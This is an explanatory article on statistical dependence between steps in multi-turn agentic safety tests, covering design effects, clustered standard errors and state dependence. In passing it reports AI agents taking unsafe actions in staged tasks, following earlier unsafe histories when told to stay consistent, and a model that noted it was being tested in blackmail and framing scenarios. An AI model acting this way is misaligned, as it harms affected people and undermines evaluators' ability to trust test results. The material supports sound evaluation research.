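# Dependence between steps in multi-turn agentic safety tests and its effect on statistical inference

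## What an agentic safety test records and what its pass rate assumes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an email account, to take many actions in a row towards a goal. An agentic safety test places an agent in a staged situation where it could do something harmful or forbidden, then checks what it did. Developers and outside evaluators reduce the results to a rate, which is the share of tasks, runs or single actions that were safe or unsafe.

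People who publish such a rate seldom state the assumptions behind it. The most important is that the results of different steps are independent. In a run of 25 actions, each action affects what the agent sees and can do next, so the 25 results are not 25 independent pieces of evidence about the agent. An analyst who treats them as independent may misestimate the risk, or estimate it correctly but with far too much confidence.

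### From instruction to verdict

The agent starts with an instruction and a first observation of its environment. It chooses an action, usually a call to a tool. The environment carries out the call and returns another observation, such as the text of a file or an error message, and the agent chooses its next action. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes, gives up or reaches a limit on the number of actions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle more finely, into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, but the action and the response to it are enough for counting steps.

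A step is one action by the agent together with the environment's response. An episode, or run, is one complete attempt, from the first prompt to the stop, and the trajectory is the ordered record of its steps. The scenario is the task, environment and instructions from which one or more episodes start. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, a suite of 4,000 agent tasks, put the same structure into symbols. Without the agent's written reasoning and closing message, which they also record, it comes to this:

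τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T), with a_t ~ π(· | h_t)

Here τ is the trajectory, a_t the action at step t, o_t the observation that follows it, and T the number of steps. The expression on the right means that the agent, π, draws each action from a distribution that depends on h_t, the history of the episode up to that point. Two episodes from the same scenario can therefore differ in content and length.

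Laboratories use different terms. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a scenario is called a "task", an episode is a "trial" and a trajectory is a "transcript". Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. This distinction matters for safety because an agent can announce a refusal after it has already sent the file.

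A violation is a step or end state that the test's rules count as unsafe. Either a program or a second language model can apply those rules, and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) uses both. Its environment logs every call to a tool on a predefined unsafe list, and a judge model separately reads the whole record and labels the episode safe or unsafe. Although the log records individual calls, the published "unsafe tool-call rate" is the share of episodes with at least one unsafe call, so an episode with one unsafe call counts the same as an episode with nine. A different scoring rule can produce a different rate from the same record.

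### One benchmark from end to end

Zhou, Jangam and colleagues (2026), in *SafePro*, assembled 275 professional tasks from nine sectors of the US economy, each with something harmful in the instruction. They adapted 195 of them from GDPval, a collection of realistic work assignments, and wrote the other 80 themselves. In one, the user asks for a legal memorandum on whether a company broke privacy law, and wants it to play down the risks so that the law firm keeps a lucrative client.

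The agent can run code, search the web and edit files, for at most 25 turns per task by default. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, then reads the instruction, the agent's actions and outputs, and the task creator's criteria for safe and unsafe conduct, and returns one verdict for the whole task. The benchmark's main metric, the unsafe rate, is the share of tasks judged unsafe. Across eight models from 2025, it ranged from 22.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 76.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5.2 at 32.8%. Each model's rate summarizes 275 verdicts, which together cover up to 6,875 turns.

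Under the judge's instructions, an agent that produces no output counts as safe, so an agent can pass because it is incompetent rather than cautious. The result also depends on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged an agent built on GPT-5-mini, it rated 55.6% of the agent's work unsafe; when Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same agent, the figure was 63.8%. The ranking of the agents held up under every judge that Zhou and colleagues tried, but the unsafe rates changed. Their main results table has no error bars on the averages or on the sector figures, some of which are based on as few as 22 tasks.

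*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that many agent benchmarks report a single run per agent, with no confidence interval, standard error or replication.

### Steps, episodes, scenarios, families

SafePro's verdicts form a fairly flat list. Other tests have more layers of grouping, which affects how much evidence a large count provides. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 2,500 episodes from 35 scenarios in seven domains. The episodes average 14.7 turns, for a total of over 36,000. A simulated user writes each new message in reply to what the agent has just done, so repeated runs of one scenario follow different paths. *BLINDSPOT* reports rates over complete trajectories unless otherwise stated, and so avoids treating 36,000 turns as 36,000 independent observations. The 2,500 episodes may not be independent observations either, because runs of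 the same scenario share a starting state, tools and policies.

Scenarios can also come in related groups. The 4,000 tasks of *AgentBoundary* are 1,000 sets of four. Within a set, Yang and colleagues keep the topic, tools and workflow the same but vary whether the request looks risky and whether the agent has permission to carry it out, so that they can compare an agent's conduct on a suspicious-looking but authorised task with its conduct on an innocent-looking but forbidden one. Because the four tasks share the same tools, an agent confused by one tool will probably have trouble with all four.

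Sometimes the family structure undermines a test altogether. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the document released with the model, on a suite of staged scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail or murder, or to frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic declined to publish full results because the model's responses often mentioned that it was in a test. The suite contained only "many similar variants of three core scenarios", so Anthropic expected the same suspicion, stated or not, in all of them, and adding more variants would not have helped.

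In statistics, a cluster is a group of observations that share a cause. Agentic safety tests have nested clusters, with steps grouped within episodes, episodes within scenarios, and scenarios within families.

### What the rate is an estimate of

The judge marked roughly 90 of SafePro's 275 tasks unsafe for GPT-5.2, a rate of 32.8%. Reporting that result takes only counting, but using it to learn about something else takes statistics. The quantity a score is meant to estimate is called the estimand, and the 32.8% has several possible estimands. An evaluator might want the unsafe rate GPT-5.2 would show over endless reruns of the same 275 tasks. More often, evaluators want the rate for harmful professional requests in general, of which the 275 are examples. A company about to deploy the agent wants to know how often it will do harm in ordinary work. The 32.8% is close to useless on its own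 for that purpose, because every SafePro task contains a harmful instruction and few real assignments do.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, name two of these quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced the work in *New Report*, which compares the two on a set of hard science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions ended up in the benchmark. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

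*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies inference, meaning conclusions about scenarios or deployments that nobody tested, as the weak point. It argues that test results for agents can satisfy every procedural requirement and still not warrant conclusions about behaviour in the field. One concern is that an agent that accumulates memory in service is no longer the system that the testers examined, and error bars cannot account for this change. Another is statistical, because an agent's unit of behaviour is a whole trajectory, which makes the usual assumption of independent observations less credible.

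### The standard error and its condition

If evaluators repeated a test with fresh scenarios and fresh runs, the rate would come out somewhat differently each time. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across such imagined repetitions. For a share p of n yes-or-no observations, the usual formula is the binomial standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For GPT-5.2 on SafePro, the standard error is √(0.328 × 0.672/275), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 27% to 38%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 22 finance tasks, where the unsafe rate was 13.6%, the standard error is about 7 points, or about half the estimate.

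A single yes-or-no observation has variance p(1 − p). The variance of a sum of observations is the sum of their variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. If the observations are independent, every covariance is zero, so the sum of n observations has variance np(1 − p) and their average has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of the average's variance, √(p(1 − p)/n).

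If observations are independent, the covariances are zero. Two observations are independent when knowing one result doesn't change the probability of the other, so the probability of two violations together is the product of their separate probabilities. Tosses of a fair coin are independent, but two steps of one episode may not be. If step 7 was a violation, most people would raise their estimate of the probability that step 8 was one too.

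Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, states this condition for ordinary question-and-answer tests. He treats the questions as independent draws from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions, which justifies conclusions about questions outside the test. He also warns against pooling several answers to the same question as if they were independent draws. In an agentic test, five episodes from one scenario correspond to five answers to one question. For questions that come in groups, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for covariance within each group.

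Rerunning an agent is still worthwhile because a single run can mislead. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 trajectories from a benchmark of software repair tasks. The single-run success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and it still varied at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness from a model's output. These figures measure success at coding, not safety. They also describe variation on a fixed set of tasks, so they do not include the uncertainty about tasks outside the benchmark.

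### A worked example

The following test is invented and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. An evaluator writes 40 scenarios and runs the agent five times on each. Each run, or episode, lasts exactly 25 steps, and a rule marks each step as safe or as a violation.

| Level | Total | Number with at least one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 40 | 4 |
| Episodes | 200 | 10 |
| Steps | 5,000 | 50 |

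The 50 violations make up 1% of all steps. They all fall in ten episodes, five in each, and those episodes come from only four scenarios, which contribute three, three, two and two episodes. The other 36 scenarios produced no violations in any of their runs.

Suppose the evaluator reports that the agent is 99% safe, with a binomial error bar based on n = 5,000. That figure is a naive pass rate, meaning the share of steps or runs that were safe, with an error bar or a conversion to a longer or shorter task that assumes the steps or runs are independent. It raises two questions.

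The formula for the uncertainty of the 1% requires a value for n. The table has three possible values, and the largest is 125 times the smallest.

Someone who gives the agent a 25-step task cares whether the task will go wrong at some point. The 1% violation rate per step doesn't determine how likely that is, even if the evaluator knows the rate exactly, because the same 50 violations could have occurred in 50 different episodes or in two.

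## Why one step depends on earlier steps

In the invented test, ten episodes contained five violations each. If every step had carried an independent 1% risk, even one episode with five violations would occur only about once in a thousand repetitions of the whole test. Violations cluster like this when steps share a cause, when one action makes another possible, or when the agent reads its earlier actions and continues the same behavior. The test itself can also create dependence, because episodes stop at different points and because a judge labeling one step may see its earlier labels.

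### Shared causes and gating

Suppose a scenario asks an agent to tidy a shared drive and remove anything that nobody needs. That vague wording stays in the context throughout the episode and is a shared cause of what the agent does at different steps. If it leads the agent to delete one colleague's files, it will probably lead the agent to delete another's, although the first deletion did not cause the second. The system prompt, which sets out the agent's role and rules, is usually the same across scenarios, so it can affect steps in all of them. A simulated user can also be a shared cause. For example, a language model playing an impatient customer may press the agent to skip an identity check at many points in the episode. If the simulated user responds to what the agent has just done, as in *BLINDSPOT*, it can also pass an effect from one step to the next, since a customer who has won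 one exception may ask for a bigger one.

Gating means that an early action opens or closes later options. An agent cannot email a password it has not read, so opening the credentials file raises the risk of a leak above zero, even if that step breaks no rule. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a model for predicting when an agent will cross a safety line, formalizes this by assuming that an agent's level of data exposure can rise during an episode but never fall. Gating can also make further violations of the same kind less likely after the first. For example, an agent that deletes the only copy of a database at step 4 cannot delete it again at step 9.

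### Episodes that end early

An agent that refuses a harmful task at step 2 leaves two safe steps in the record, while one that accepts may leave 25, so risky episodes can supply most of the steps in a pooled count. Stopping the test at the first violation has the opposite effect because it shortens risky episodes. It also prevents any episode from containing two violations, so the record can't be used to tell whether one violation tends to lead to another.

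Some runs end before the agent has had a chance to do anything unsafe. The judge in *SafeHarness* (2026), a security system for deployed agents, has a separate label for runs in which the agent produced nothing meaningful and never reached a safety-critical decision. Without such a label, these runs may count as safe, as runs with no output do in SafePro. A step limit also loses information about what a slow agent would have done next.

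### Labels that influence other labels

Even if an agent's actions were independent, their labels might not be. *StepSafe* (2026), which trains monitors to interrupt agents in time, starts from benchmarks with one safety label per trajectory. A language model reads each unsafe trajectory and marks the first visible sign of trouble, the boundary, and the last action at which the harm was still preventable. A step's position relative to these landmarks determines whether its label is "continue", "ask" or "stop". This is a reasonable way to train a monitor, but the 25 labels in a 25-step unsafe trajectory rest on only a few separate judgements. In a safe trajectory of the same length, every step gets "continue", so all 25 labels rest on one judgement.

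In *SafetyDrift*, an agent that enters the "violated" state stays there, because it can't undo an action such as sending an email. Calculating the rate of unsafe steps from these states would therefore count one leak at step 5 of a 25-step episode as 21 unsafe steps.

Judges can also copy earlier verdicts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) used 441 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's mistake in 66% of these cases when it didn't see the wrong label and in 82% when it did. The classifier had labelled the other 219 cases correctly. GPT-4.1 got 167 of those right on its own, but changed 17 of the 167 verdicts (10%) when the prompt contained a wrong label. These were second verdicts on the same item, whereas a judge working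 through an episode gives a first verdict on each new step, so the effect there could be weaker or stronger.

The dependence could also be negative, with one decision making the same decision less likely at the next step. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, asked three AI judges to accept or reject 30 research proposals in one shared context, and repeated this with 200 shuffled orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. The negative effect remained for all three judges in a statistical model that accounted for differences in quality between proposals and in strictness between batches.

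Strictness varied considerably between batches. For GPT-5.4-mini, Li and Ding's estimates imply that a proposal with a 50% chance of acceptance in a typical batch would have about a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter. Labels within a batch therefore resemble each other because they share the same level of strictness, although neighbouring labels tend to differ. Both effects may occur when a judge labels a whole episode in one pass. Judging each step in a separate call, with the earlier steps visible but their labels hidden, prevents one label from directly affecting the next.

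### Heterogeneity and state dependence

Economists found the same problem in employment records. Someone who was unemployed last year is more likely than average to be unemployed this year. Unemployment may have damaged the person's prospects, or those prospects may have been poor all along. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first "true" state dependence and the second, which comes from heterogeneity, "spurious" state dependence. For agents, heterogeneity means that some episodes or scenarios are riskier than others throughout. True state dependence means that an earlier step changes the risk at later steps.

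Heckman explains the difference with urns of red and black balls. At each trial a person draws a ball, puts it back, and experiences the event if the ball was red. If some urns contain more red balls than others, people who have drawn red before are more likely to draw it again, even though their earlier draws did not change what was in the urns. If instead all the urns start out the same and every red draw adds more red balls, past draws still predict future ones, but now because each red draw makes another more likely.

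Two hypothetical agents show how different causes of dependence can produce similar records. For the first agent, one episode in twenty has a 20% risk of a violation at every step, and the others have no risk. For the second agent, the same probabilities apply to every episode. The risk is 1% at step 1. At each later step, it is 20% if the previous step was a violation and 0.8% if it was safe.

| | First agent (heterogeneity) | Second agent (state dependence) |
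|---|---|---|
| Violations as a share of all steps | 1% | 1% |
| Risk right after a violation | 20% | 20% |
| Risk right after a safe step | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Risk at step 8 if the evaluator forces a violation at step 7 of randomly chosen episodes | 1% | 20% |
| Risk at step 8 if the evaluator replaces a violation at step 7 with a safe step | 20% | 0.8% |

The two agents are identical in the first three rows, which come from watching them, but opposite in the last two, which come from changing an early step. Blocking the first violation therefore protects the rest of the episode with the second agent but not with the first. The first agent's evaluator should instead look for whatever is wrong with those few episodes.

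A longer record gives some evidence of why the steps are dependent. Two steps after a violation, the risk is still 20% for the first agent but only about 5% for the second. This evidence is not conclusive, because heterogeneity can fade too. In another of Heckman's urn models, someone swaps some of the balls at random after each trial, regardless of what the person drew. Similarly, when an agent browses several web pages with hostile instructions and then moves on to harmless ones, its risk rises for a few steps and falls again regardless of what it does.

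Heckman recounts that early studies of accident-prone people tried and failed to separate the two explanations using only the number of accidents per person. The analyst needs each person's history over time. Likewise, an analyst can't separate the explanations using a safety report that gives the number of violations per episode but not their order.

With the full histories, an analyst can fit a regression. In the notation of an agentic test it is:

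d(i, t) = φ(i) + δ · Σ d(i, t′) + U(i, t), summed over all t′ < t

Here d(i, t) is 1 if step t of episode i is a violation and 0 otherwise, φ(i) is the episode's own baseline risk, and U is chance. The coefficient δ is the effect of each earlier violation. If the analyst pools all episodes and gives them one baseline, the differences in φ(i) end up in the error term. Risky episodes have more violations both before step t and at step t, so the estimate of δ is too high. In Heckman's data on married women past their childbearing years, earlier employment raised later employment, but methods that control poorly for lasting differences between the women "dramatically overstate" the effect.

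*When to Intervene?* (2026) studied how agents recover from errors. Agents that had recovered from one error on their own recovered from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. The study concludes that experience of recovery helps agents recover again. However, these percentages could also arise without that effect, because some types of error are easier to recover from than others. An agent that met an easy type twice could recover both times without having gained anything from the first.

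An evaluator can edit an early step and run the agent again, whereas a labour economist cannot go back and give someone a job they did not have. *DailySafe* (2026), a test of everyday conversations with text and images, did this with 60 cases, changing one earlier user message and keeping the final request the same. In one case, the user wants to drive into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and the vehicle is 2.26 metres high in one version and 2.00 metres in the other. Claude Opus 5.5 went along with the request in 3% of trials when the danger was present and in 73% when the edit had removed it. For GPT-6 Sol, the figures were 17% and 85%. This kind of dependence is desirable, since an assistant that ignored the vehicle's height would be unsafe. Dependence is worrying when an agent misbehaves because it has misbehaved before.

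### Self-conditioning

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for this dependence in a task that needs almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an error in one turn does not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

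The experiment covered seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even for Qwen3-32B, the best of them, the chance of completing a run without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns also declined as runs went on.

One explanation is that a long context makes a model less accurate, whatever the context contains. The other is self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

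Even when every earlier answer in the history was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length does some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Because the experimenters set the histories themselves, this further drop is due to state dependence and not to some runs being harder than others.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all earlier turns were correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in those turns increased.

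Thinking removed the effect in Qwen3 models. In thinking mode, which uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, they were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many past answers in the history were wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: the training rewards success at the task rather than a likely continuation of the text, and the reasoning from earlier turns is absent from the context, so the model works out each turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Simpler remedies were less effective. Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still conditioned on their errors, and instructions to recheck the previous total had mixed results. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but this is possible only because a running total can be updated without the older ones.

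These are arithmetic errors, and a safety violation may not spread in the same way. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks, and estimated that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody changed the early steps, so an agent that repeated a mistake may have been imitating itself or may have been unable to do the task.

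### The record and the world

Later experiments changed more specific parts of the history. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a running count, a code and a sum, or say that it had already seen the code. It never lost count in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited one line of the model's past output to make the count 10 too high. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. When an exact reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

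Adding a block of irrelevant text before each record also made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, whereas any effect on the codes and sums was much smaller. Serval compares the count with the true number, so a single slip makes every later line wrong until the model recovers. Under the rule that Sinha and colleagues used, the same slip would be one error. An earlier version of Serval's scoring distorted the dependence in another way, by giving each line only one error label in a fixed order of priority. A wrong count hid a wrong sum on the same line, so arithmetic errors seemed to disappear once the count had slipped. A safety judge that has to choose one type of violation per step will also hide errors.

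Copying may explain part of why earlier steps affect later ones. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small language models were more likely to write a tool call after the record showed it had failed than before they had tried it. The presence of the call's text in the record accounted for 83% of this effect, regardless of the recorded outcome. Deleting the failed attempt does not reliably prevent the agent from repeating it, because deletion restores the context in which the agent chose that call.

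In a real agent, an earlier step also changes the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the record and the environment in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They saved agents in the middle of a task, edited either the record or the environment, and let another model continue. In 319 saved states, the agent had entered a wrong value. The new model got 66% of the next few entries right when a note pointed out the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative but of the same length. When they rewrote the record as if the agent had entered the right value but left the wrong one in the environment, the share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%.

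Their second experiment varied whether a database write had taken effect and whether the record reported success or failure. When the write had taken effect, a report of success raised the share of completed tasks from 38% to 49%. When it had not, the same report lowered the share from 45% to 28%. The effect of an agent's history therefore depends on what its earlier actions did to the environment, and an evaluator who edits only the text of that history may measure an effect that would not occur in a normal run.

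Some of the difference in accuracy in the first experiment may have come from the step limit. Pakhomov and colleagues allowed 24 further steps, and the proportion of runs that used them all ranged from 60% with the helpful note to 80% with the falsified record. Both experiments measured success at ordinary tasks, not safety.

The order of events can also matter. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks when the clarified request came first and in 42.8% when an ambiguous version did. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as common in coding tasks as in writing tasks, perhaps because later code builds on earlier code. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the order effect may partly reflect the weight models give to recent text.

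### Unsafe histories in measured doses

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested whether past violations lead to new ones. The benchmark has 100 short scenarios in ten fields, including healthcare, finance and academic integrity. In one, a student has joined a chat to find leaked exam material, paid for it and used it to plan revision. The model then chooses between two safe actions, such as telling the instructor, and two unsafe ones, such as continuing to use the material. The scenario supplies the three earlier actions as the model's history, so the model did not take them itself.

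Seventeen models faced each scenario under two system prompts. One was neutral. The other added an instruction to keep to the course that the earlier actions had set. These are the rates of unsafe choices for eight of the models, after three unsafe actions:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Instruction to stay consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
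| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

To test whether the instruction alone caused the high rates, Rodríguez Salgado kept it in place and varied the number of unsafe past actions from zero to three. With an entirely safe history, 16 of the 17 models chose an unsafe action in at most 7% of scenarios, and GPT-4o mini did so in 8%. The high rates therefore required both the instruction and an unsafe history.

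The number of earlier unsafe actions needed to change a model's behaviour varied widely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, one unsafe action raised the rate from 4% to 100%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 44% after one unsafe action and 98% after two. For GPT-5.5, it stayed at 3% or below after one and rose to 76% after two. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it reached only 18% after three.

This experiment shows state dependence under the consistency instruction, because only the history changed. The evidence under the neutral prompt is weaker, because Rodríguez Salgado tested only the histories with three unsafe actions. An unsafe-choice rate of 0% after such a history suggests little or no effect. Gemini's rate was 76%, but there is no rate after safe histories to compare it with, so it may reflect the history or a general tendency to choose unsafe options. Gemini's rate also fell to 47% when the answer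 options appeared in a different order.

The individual percentages are also uncertain, since each comes from one response per scenario and has no confidence interval. Claude Opus 4.7 chose unsafe actions in 91% of scenarios in the main test but about 70% in the dose experiment, although both used the same instruction and the same number of unsafe past actions.

The design also differs from a real episode. The histories are brief summaries written by the experimenter, without tool calls or results, and the test ends after each model makes one choice. The experimenter turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it, which could matter a great deal because reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task.

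Even so, the same 100 scenarios produced almost no state dependence in some models and nearly complete state dependence in others, and one added instruction took GPT-5.5 from 0% to 96%. An evaluator therefore cannot reuse an estimate of state dependence from another model, or from the same model under another prompt. The evaluator has to measure it with the agent, prompt and reasoning settings that the test uses, for example by restarting the agent from saved states with different early steps.

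## How dependence widens the error bars

In the invented test, 1% of the 5,000 steps were violations, and the formula for independent observations gives that rate a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. If violations tend to occur in the same episodes, the covariances between steps within an episode are positive and 0.14 is too small. The size of the underestimate depends on how strongly the steps correlate and how many share a cluster.

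### The design effect

Take k clusters of m observations each, so that n = km. Suppose that every observation has variance σ², that any two observations in the same cluster have correlation ρ, and that different clusters are independent. Counting each pair in both orders, a cluster has m(m − 1) pairs, each with covariance ρσ². The sum of its observations therefore has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

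Adding up the k clusters and dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall average:

Var(ȳ) = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor, σ²/n, is the variance under independence. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and ρ is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

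When ρ = 0, the design effect is 1 and the error bar stays the same. When ρ = 1, all observations in a cluster are identical, so the design effect is m and the evaluator effectively has only k observations. Negative correlation, such as Li and Ding found between neighbouring verdicts of AI judges, makes the naive error bar too wide.

A cluster of m observations carries as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. As m grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this effect in language models that rated the same item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt. Asking a judge the same question ten times is therefore a poor way to get more evidence about an episode.

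Sample-size rules for safety tests are also stated in independent observations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that at a harm rate of 1%, a test needs 299 approximately independent prompts to keep the risk of false certification below 5%. AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, meets this requirement only if its design effect is below about 1.7. That limit is approximate because the design effect describes variance, not the whole distribution of rare events.

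### The running example

Real clusters differ in size, and evaluators don't know ρ in advance. The clustered standard error avoids both problems by estimating the variance directly from the cluster totals:

SE = (1/n) · √( k/(k − 1) · Σ_c [ Σ_i (y_ic − ȳ) ]² )

Here y_ic is observation i in cluster c, and ȳ is the overall average. For each cluster, the analyst takes the number of violations, subtracts the number expected at the average rate, and squares the result. Miller brought this method from the social sciences to language model testing. His formula is the same sum in a different form, without the factor k/(k − 1), a common correction for small numbers of clusters.

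At the average rate of 1%, an episode of 25 steps has an expected 0.25 violations. In the invented test, ten episodes exceed that by 4.75 and the other 190 fall short by 0.25. The squared differences add up to 237.5, which gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points with clustering by episode. A scenario has 125 steps and an expected 1.25 violations. Two scenarios exceed that by 13.75, two exceed it by 8.75, and 36 fall short by 1.25. Their squared differences add up to 587.5, which gives a standard error of 0.49 points with clustering by scenario.

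| Unit treated as independent | Number of units | Standard error (points) | Design effect | Effective steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 5,000 | 0.14 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.72% to 1.28% |
| Episode | 200 | 0.31 | 4.8 | about 1,040 | 0.39% to 1.61% |
| Scenario | 40 | 0.49 | 12.2 | about 410 | 0.04% to 1.96% |

The design effect for episodes agrees with the formula. Two steps of the same episode have a correlation of 0.158, and 1 + 24 × 0.158 is 4.8. The design effect for scenarios also includes the correlation between steps from different episodes of the same scenario. That correlation is only 0.071, but it adds more to the design effect because each step is paired with 100 steps from the scenario's other episodes and only 24 from its own. The sum is 1 + 24 × 0.158 + 100 × 0.071, or 11.9, and multiplying by 40/39 gives 12.2.

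Longer episodes would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.158 between steps, the 25 steps of an episode provide as much information as 5.2 independent steps. If the correlation stayed the same, 250 steps would provide as much as 6.2, and no episode, however long, would provide more than 6.3.

Miller's measurements show that errors of this size occur in practice. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test with three or four questions per passage.

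Questions generated from a common source can be even more alike. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance, with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The intraclass correlation within rules averaged 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40. At an accuracy of 75%, the 95% interval widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. With the wider interval, the benchmark could no longer separate its three leading models. Safety suites that produce many variants of a few core scenarios run the same risk.

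### Resampling whole clusters

The bootstrap also estimates a standard error, by drawing new samples from the observed data to imitate repetitions of the test. In the cluster bootstrap, the analyst draws 40 scenarios at random from the 40 in the test, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn scenario includes all its episodes and steps. The analyst calculates the rate, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and uses the standard deviation of the rates as the standard error and their middle 95% as the interval.

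Drawing whole scenarios preserves any dependence within them without requiring the analyst to model it, whereas drawing individual steps would break up the episodes and reproduce the naive error. In the running example, drawing whole scenarios gives an interval from 0.2% to about 2.0%. The lower end is more believable than the 0.04% in the table, which comes from a symmetric interval around a rate that can't be negative.

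*PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of agents on engineering design, uses a two-stage bootstrap. It draws tasks with replacement, then resamples the three runs within each selected task. The second stage can make the interval too wide, because each task's average already reflects the random variation between its runs. In the running example, it would raise the bootstrap standard error from 0.48 to 0.53 points.

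### Choosing the cluster

Whether 0.49 points is the right standard error depends on the claim. Some claims concern only the 40 scenarios in the test. For example, a developer may want to know whether an update made an agent worse on the company's own list of forbidden acts, or a regulator may prescribe a fixed suite. Only the runs would then differ between repetitions of the test, so the analyst can calculate the standard error from the variance among the five episode rates within each scenario, combined across scenarios. This gives a standard error of 0.24 points.

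One argument for stopping at that figure is that evaluators write scenarios by hand, choose them for their severity, and rarely draw them from a definable population. A standard error for "new scenarios" assumes random sampling that did not happen, and no formula can be used to calculate how another author's scenarios would differ from these.

The opposing argument is that almost nobody cares about those 40 scenarios for their own sake, because people read a safety score as evidence about situations that the test left out. The rerun error can also make the score look more precise than it is, since it falls to nearly zero with enough reruns. In the running example, even unlimited reruns would lower the error for new scenarios only from 0.49 to about 0.43 points. The remaining 0.43 points come from having tried only 40 scenarios.

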